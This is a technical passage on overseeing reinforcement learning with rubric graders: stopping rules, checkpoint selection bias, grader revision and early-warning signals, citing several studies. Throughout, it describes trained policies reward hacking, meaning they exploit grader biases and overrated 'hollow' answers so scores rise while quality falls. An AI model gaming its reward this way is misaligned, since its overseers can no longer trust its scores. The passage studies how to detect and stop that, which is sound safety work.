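Grader error appears as a rising false pass rate, while rubric error appears when experts pass more criteria but rate the answers lower. A team that collected only criterion verdicts couldn't tell a rubric error from a sound reward, because the data would be identical. Overall ratings fall from 4.5 to 3.8 in both of the last two rows, so a team with only those ratings wouldn't know whether a better grader could help.

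The comparison between the last two columns should use the same weights as the reward. If experts pass more of the minor criteria but fewer of the heavily weighted ones, the unweighted pass rate can rise while the weighted rubric score falls. The drop in the overall rating would then not be evidence against the rubric.

A small drop in the overall rating also needs checking before anyone rewrites a rubric. If correctness and relevance hold steady and only conciseness falls, the experts may prefer shorter answers than the intended readers do. For a literature survey, where breadth is part of the task, a longer answer may be what the developers wanted.

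A single verdict can involve both a grader error and a rubric fault. *MetaRubric* describes a question about how often to have a checkup, where one criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer only remarked that guidelines differ between regions and recommended no frequency, but the grader passed it. An expert would have failed it on that criterion, so the grader was wrong. But a policy that asked for the location and still recommended no frequency would correctly pass the criterion without helping the patient. A stricter grader would therefore push the policy towards asking for the location, but the rubric would have to change before the policy was rewarded for recommending a frequency.

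## Using the measurements to stop training, choose a checkpoint or update the grader

A team that re-validates its grader should decide in advance what it will do with the results. Agreement between the grader and the experts may fall, the gap between their scores may widen, or the experts' score for the answers may drop. All three can happen in the same run, but only a drop in the experts' score means the answers have become worse.

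### Agreement can fall while answers improve

The table extends the earlier example in which doctors grade answers from steps 0 and 400. The grader wrongly marks 5% of met criteria as unmet at every step, while its false pass rate rises.

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert pass rate | 40% | 48% | 52% | 44% |
| False pass rate | 18% | 30% | 45% | 62% |
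| Grader's pass rate | 49% | 61% | 71% | 77% |
| Gap between the two pass rates | 9 points | 13 points | 19 points | 33 points |
| Agreement | 87% | 82% | 76% | 63% |

By step 400, agreement has fallen by 11 points and the gap has more than doubled, but the share of criteria that experts pass has also risen by 12 points. A team that stopped at step 200 because agreement had fallen would give up a third of that improvement.

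The answers can keep improving because the reward only has to favour better answers over worse ones on balance, and Youden's J is still 0.50 at step 400. But J is also positive at step 600 (0.33), when quality is falling. As the example of hollow answers showed, training can still spread a kind of answer that the grader overrates when J is positive.

The gap can also widen without any change in the grader's error rates. For example, with a false pass rate of 20% and a false fail rate of 10%, the gap grows from 5 to 11 points if the policy gets worse and the expert pass rate falls from 50% to 30%.

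Falling agreement or a widening gap is therefore a reason to check more often and read the answers that the grader wrongly passed, while a falling expert score is a reason to stop training. The expert score should include overall ratings that experts give without seeing the rubric, because answers can also get worse in ways that no criterion covers.

### A stopping rule

Suppose a team plans ten checks with 100 prompts each. One workable rule is:

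1. Before training, write down which expert score will decide, when the checks will take place, how large a fall counts (the threshold), and how many bad results in a row it takes to stop (the patience). Here the patience is two.
2. At each check, compare the expert score for each prompt with its score at the best earlier checkpoint, and average the differences. Use the anchor responses to correct for any change in the experts' standards.
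3. If the average has fallen by more than the threshold, pause training. Have experts grade answers from both checkpoints to 100 new prompts.
4. If the new answers show a fall beyond the threshold too, stop. If not, resume training and bring the next check forward.
5. If agreement falls or the gap widens while the expert score holds up, continue training but halve the time to the next check.

The threshold depends on the noise. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 2 points. A threshold of 3.3 points then gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check.

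Ten such checks would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. The team could raise the threshold to 5.2 points, which keeps the total risk to about 5%, but a check would then detect a real 5-point fall only 47% of the time. Confirming an alarm on new prompts works better. With the 3.3-point threshold at both stages, the risk of wrongly stopping the run is about 2.5%, and a check detects a real 5-point fall 65% of the time. The team needs the extra 200 gradings only after an alarm.

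These figures assume that the team chose the earlier checkpoint in advance. If the team instead compares against the highest-scoring checkpoint so far, false alarms will be more frequent, because that checkpoint's score is probably partly due to luck and an unchanged policy will tend to score lower. The confirmation removes this advantage because both checkpoints answer new prompts.

Patience without a threshold is much less reliable. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a method that frees processors on shared training platforms by ending a run after a set number of consecutive declines in the evaluation score. It keeps the checkpoint from before the declines. But if a policy's quality isn't changing and each evaluation has independent noise, ten evaluations will include two declines in a row 77% of the time, and three in a row 23% of the time.

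As long as the team saves its checkpoints, waiting for another result uses computing time and expert gradings but does not sacrifice quality. Pausing training during the confirmation saves most of that computing time.

A team can't skip these checks by reusing the stopping step from an earlier run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking becomes dominant in models learning to write code. The timing varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs, and the initial rate of hacking did not determine it. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of likely onset steps, and used it to find an order of training tasks that let the model train 96.6% longer without hacking. But hacking is often easy to detect automatically in code, and rubric-graded answers offer no such check.

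### Why the best checkpoint is overrated

After training stops, the obvious choice is the checkpoint with the highest expert score, but that score probably overstates its quality. Each score combines the checkpoint's true quality with noise from the sampled answers and the experts' mistakes. The highest score tends to belong to a good checkpoint whose score was also raised by noise.

The table shows how much luck adds on average when all the checkpoints are equally good and their noise is independent.

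| Checkpoints compared | Excess in the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 25 | 1.97 | 3.9 points |

The excess is smaller if one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also reduces it, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. Still, some excess probably remains in most published peaks, including the HealthBench and Rubric Dropout peaks described earlier.

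*Autorubric* reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. Training ran for 50 steps. The researchers scored the policy on 81 validation prompts every five steps and reported step 25, the best of the ten monitored checkpoints. Its average score was 0.795, up 0.039 from 0.756 before training (p = 0.032). But they chose the checkpoint and measured its gain on the same 81 prompts, and the p-value doesn't account for choosing the best of ten. The paper acknowledges both problems.

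The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference between two checkpoints. All five checkpoints from step 15 to step 35 scored above the starting point. If they were equally good, a rough calculation suggests that picking the highest would have inflated the measured gain by about 0.014, or about a third of the reported gain.

The researchers then generated new answers from the base model and the step-25 policy and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain shrank to 0.023, with a p-value of 0.243. Scores rose on 25 prompts, fell on 18 and stayed the same on 38. Selection bias would produce a drop like this, but so could the change of grader. The second test reused the same 81 prompts, so it couldn't correct for the chosen policy happening to do well on them. No expert graded either set of answers.

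Choosing an earlier checkpoint over the last one was still sensible, because by step 45 of the 50-step run the validation score had fallen to 0.629, far below the starting point. The evidence that training went on too long is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain at step 25.

To measure the gain fairly, a team should set aside prompts that play no part in choosing the checkpoint. Experts grade the chosen checkpoint's and the base model's answers to those prompts once. With 100 prompts, one expert per answer and the earlier figure of $25 per grading, this costs $5,000. If the result is disappointing, the team shouldn't try the runner-up on the same prompts, because those prompts would then be part of the selection. When several checkpoints' scores are within the margin of error, the earliest is a sensible choice because it has had the least training on the grader's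 mistakes.

### The full cycle with a model as the expert

Ye and Benton tested a complete cycle of training, checking, stopping and updating the grader. They used a frontier Claude model in place of the human expert throughout, so their results measure success by that model's judgment.

Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the stand-in, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the stand-in. The grader was based on the same model as the policy. To find the best achievable result, Ye and Benton also trained directly on the stand-in's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This training raised the stand-in's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and by 18 for plans. Ye and Benton report the other methods' results as a share of these gains.

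The version that updated the grader's prompt worked as follows:

1. The stand-in grades new answers from the current policy.
2. A model writes 10 to 20 candidate grading rubrics, each based on ten graded answers. The three whose scores best match the stand-in's on validation answers become the new grader.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps.
4. The stand-in grades 100 answers. If the average score has fallen by more than one standard deviation since the last checkpoint, training stops and the cycle starts again from step 1. If not, the policy trains for another 50 steps.

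Most of the gradings were for tracking overoptimization (the point where more reward brings lower quality) and choosing between graders. A rubric needed only ten graded answers, but choosing between the candidate graders took 800 stories or 960 plans, and each check for overoptimization took another 100 answers.

The rule doesn't specify which standard deviation to use. If it is the standard error of the difference between two averages, training would stop by chance at 16% of checks even if the policy hadn't changed. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, the rule would detect only very large falls.

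The table shows the share of the achievable gain that each method recovered and how many fewer gradings it needed than training directly on the stand-in's scores.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original grader, stopped when the stand-in's score fell | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric prompts, updated after each stop | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
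| Fine-tuned grader, fewer gradings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, more gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For plans, updating the rubric did no better than keeping the original grader and stopping training in time. For stories, updating helped, but performance hardly improved after the first update. Giving the grader a few complete examples of the stand-in's gradings mostly didn't help, though separate examples for each story prompt also recovered about 35%.

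A re-aligned grader usually did not regain the agreement it had at step 0. Ye and Benton measured this for stories at step 350, after collecting new feedback on the current policy's answers and rewriting the prompts. They suggest that the grader's judgment becomes increasingly hard to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it.

Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights instead of its prompt. Ye and Benton updated these graders at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for a measured decline. A grader trained only on the stand-in's numerical scores, without its written feedback, led to overoptimization within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the most successful version.

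Even the cheaper versions would be expensive with human experts. The smallest fine-tuning set-up for stories needed 3,000 gradings before training began and 1,500 more at each update. At $25 per grading, the first 3,000 would cost $75,000. The results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs per method.

#### Agreement as a predictor

Ye and Benton also asked whether agreement could predict the effect of further training. For each prompt, they correlated the advantages calculated from the grader's scores with those from the stand-in's, then averaged over prompts. The reasoning is that training changes an answer's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage. The stand-in's average score, $S$, should then change by about

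$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R\,A\right],$$

where $\eta$ reflects the size of the update, $R$ is the stand-in's score for an answer, and $A$ is the advantage under the grader. If both favour the same answers, the expected value is positive and quality should rise.

In practice, quality sometimes fell while the correlation was positive. Estimates based on this kind of approximation overwhelmingly predicted improvement, even during declines. Ye and Benton suggest this is because incoherent, invented or overlong text can cause a sudden collapse, which a calculation based on small, smooth changes would miss.

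Agreement was more useful for comparing graders. Among graders built in similar ways, those with higher initial agreement generally produced better policies. Agreement fell during training, and tended to fall faster for graders that were easier to exploit. These findings support checking more closely when agreement falls, but a positive correlation is not evidence that training can safely continue.

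### Cheaper signals for timing expert checks

#### The self-internalization gap

The self-internalization gap, one of the triggers described earlier, can also help to choose a checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate it from answers that the policy writes with the rubric in its prompt:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right].$$

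Here $|D|$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of answers per prompt, and $o_{i,j}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$. $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the answer without the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the same average with the rubric. The result is normally negative and rises towards zero as the gap between the two closes, so the best checkpoint should be the one where it peaks.

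Mahmoud and colleagues found that this peak came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every main run. For the medical runs with the weak grader, which used policies of three sizes, they also calculated the regret, the panel reward a team would lose by choosing a checkpoint from a signal instead of the panel's scores. Choosing by the self-internalization gap lost at most 0.13%, while choosing by the training reward lost 0.45–1.81%. Choosing by the gap gave the panel's best checkpoint for the two smaller policies and one 75 steps too early for the largest.

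These runs were a fairly easy test, since even the worst choice lost less than 2%. Mahmoud and colleagues also found the peaks afterwards, when they could see the whole curve. During a run, a team sees only the curve so far and can't tell whether a drop means the peak has passed or is only temporary.

The signal would be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the policy could then close the gap by matching worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in both weak-grader runs, and the answers did not get worse. The panel's average score for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

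But the signal does not detect faults that the rubric does not cover. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the panel preferred the base model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

#### Reward polarization

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, monitored reward polarization, which is the share of answers that score either 0 or at least 0.99. They trained a policy in rounds, and in each round the current policy wrote the rubrics for its own next stage of training. Their rule stops after round $n$ if polarization $P_n$ exceeds both 0.15 and twice the previous round's value:

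$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1}).$$

They continued training a 30-billion-parameter model past this point to see what would happen. The task score in the table is an average over three research and search benchmarks.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarization | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.195 | 0.249 | 0.767 |
| Stopping threshold | – | 0.192 | 0.150 | 0.390 | 0.498 |
| Average training reward | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
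| Task score | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | Training collapsed |

The warning came at round 3, when the task score had barely changed, and the collapse followed in round 4. The training reward was still rising at that point. But the rule reacts only to sudden jumps. Polarization in round 4 was 0.249, below the threshold of 0.390, so a team that missed the first warning would not have received another until round 5.

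The rule also doesn't match the reported result for a 14-billion-parameter model. Mei and colleagues report that it correctly stopped training at round 3, when polarization had risen 2.4-fold from 0.026. Polarization was then about 0.06, well below the minimum of 0.15, so the rule as printed would not have stopped the run. They measured polarization between rounds with different rubrics, and it is unclear how well the signal works from step to step when the rubrics stay the same.

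#### Searching the training logs

A model can also search the training logs for the point where a shortcut began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but is not told which bias they planted in the grader. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began.

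In the six runs where a policy exploited a planted bias, the better version of the agent placed the onset an average of 20 steps from the reference. Its largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the shortcut spread gradually. General-purpose coding agents had average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers at fixed steps without comparing them over time, failed to detect the problem in three runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

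Each of the six runs contained a single planted bias, but real graders can have several. Because every run contained hacking, the test couldn't measure false alarms. The agent also worked on completed logs, so it could compare early answers with much later ones. During a live run, the shortcut might not yet be common enough to recognise.

#### What these signals can't decide

A warning signal can improve a run if the team acts on it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a hacking detector gave a warning led to higher win rates than ordinary training or training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. But the experiment used a learned reward model rather than a rubric grader, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

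None of these methods has been shown to replace experts. Their tests relied on model judges, benchmark scores or planted biases, and none measured whether a signal predicts a fall in expert verdicts on rubric criteria. A team can use the signals to schedule an expert check earlier, but the lack of a warning is not a reason to cancel a planned check.

### What to do after a stop

If experts confirm a fall, the team can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, change the grader or revise the rubric. It will often need to do more than one of these.

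The team should usually roll back to an earlier checkpoint before training with an updated grader. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse overoptimization, so training with a better grader may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. If that checkpoint does well enough on fresh prompts, the team can keep it and end the run.

If more training is worthwhile, the expert data help decide what to change. A rising false pass rate suggests a problem with the grader or its prompt. If outputs pass more criteria but their overall ratings fall, that suggests a problem with the rubric. Experts have to judge outputs against all new or reworded criteria in a revised rubric, because their earlier verdicts don't apply to those criteria and the grader's accuracy on them is unknown.

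The team must then validate the changed grader on current outputs, because a check on base-policy answers alone can miss differences between graders. Ye and Benton took fine-tuned graders from successive updates and used each one to train a new policy from the beginning. The graders agreed with the stand-in expert about equally well on answers close to the base policy's, but after several hundred steps the later graders agreed with it consistently better. Two later graders recovered the full achievable gain, while the one that had learned only from base-policy answers did not.

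Before training resumes, experts' verdicts should cover answers from:

- the checkpoint where training will resume
- the checkpoint where the team stopped, because those answers contain the faults that the old grader missed
- the base policy, to show whether the repair has made the grader worse on ordinary answers.

If the rubric hasn't changed, the team can reuse its existing verdicts and only needs to run the new grader. But it shouldn't test the new grader on answers it used to write the new prompt or fine-tune the grader, because the grader would look better than it is.

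Suppose the team in the opening example writes a stricter grading prompt and plans to resume training from step 400. Each cell gives the false pass rate, the false fail rate and Youden's J.

| Answers from | Old prompt | Stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 0 | 18%, 5%, 0.77 | 8%, 30%, 0.62 |
| Step 400 | 45%, 5%, 0.50 | 15%, 25%, 0.60 |
| Step 600 | 62%, 5%, 0.33 | 20%, 25%, 0.55 |

The stricter prompt is better on answers from step 400, where its false pass rate is a third of the old prompt's. It looks worse on base-policy answers, and a team that checked only those would probably reject it. Switching prompts would drop the average reward from 71% to 46% even though the policy is the same, so the team should start a new reward curve. The policy will begin adapting to the new prompt as soon as training resumes, so the next expert check should come sooner than originally scheduled.
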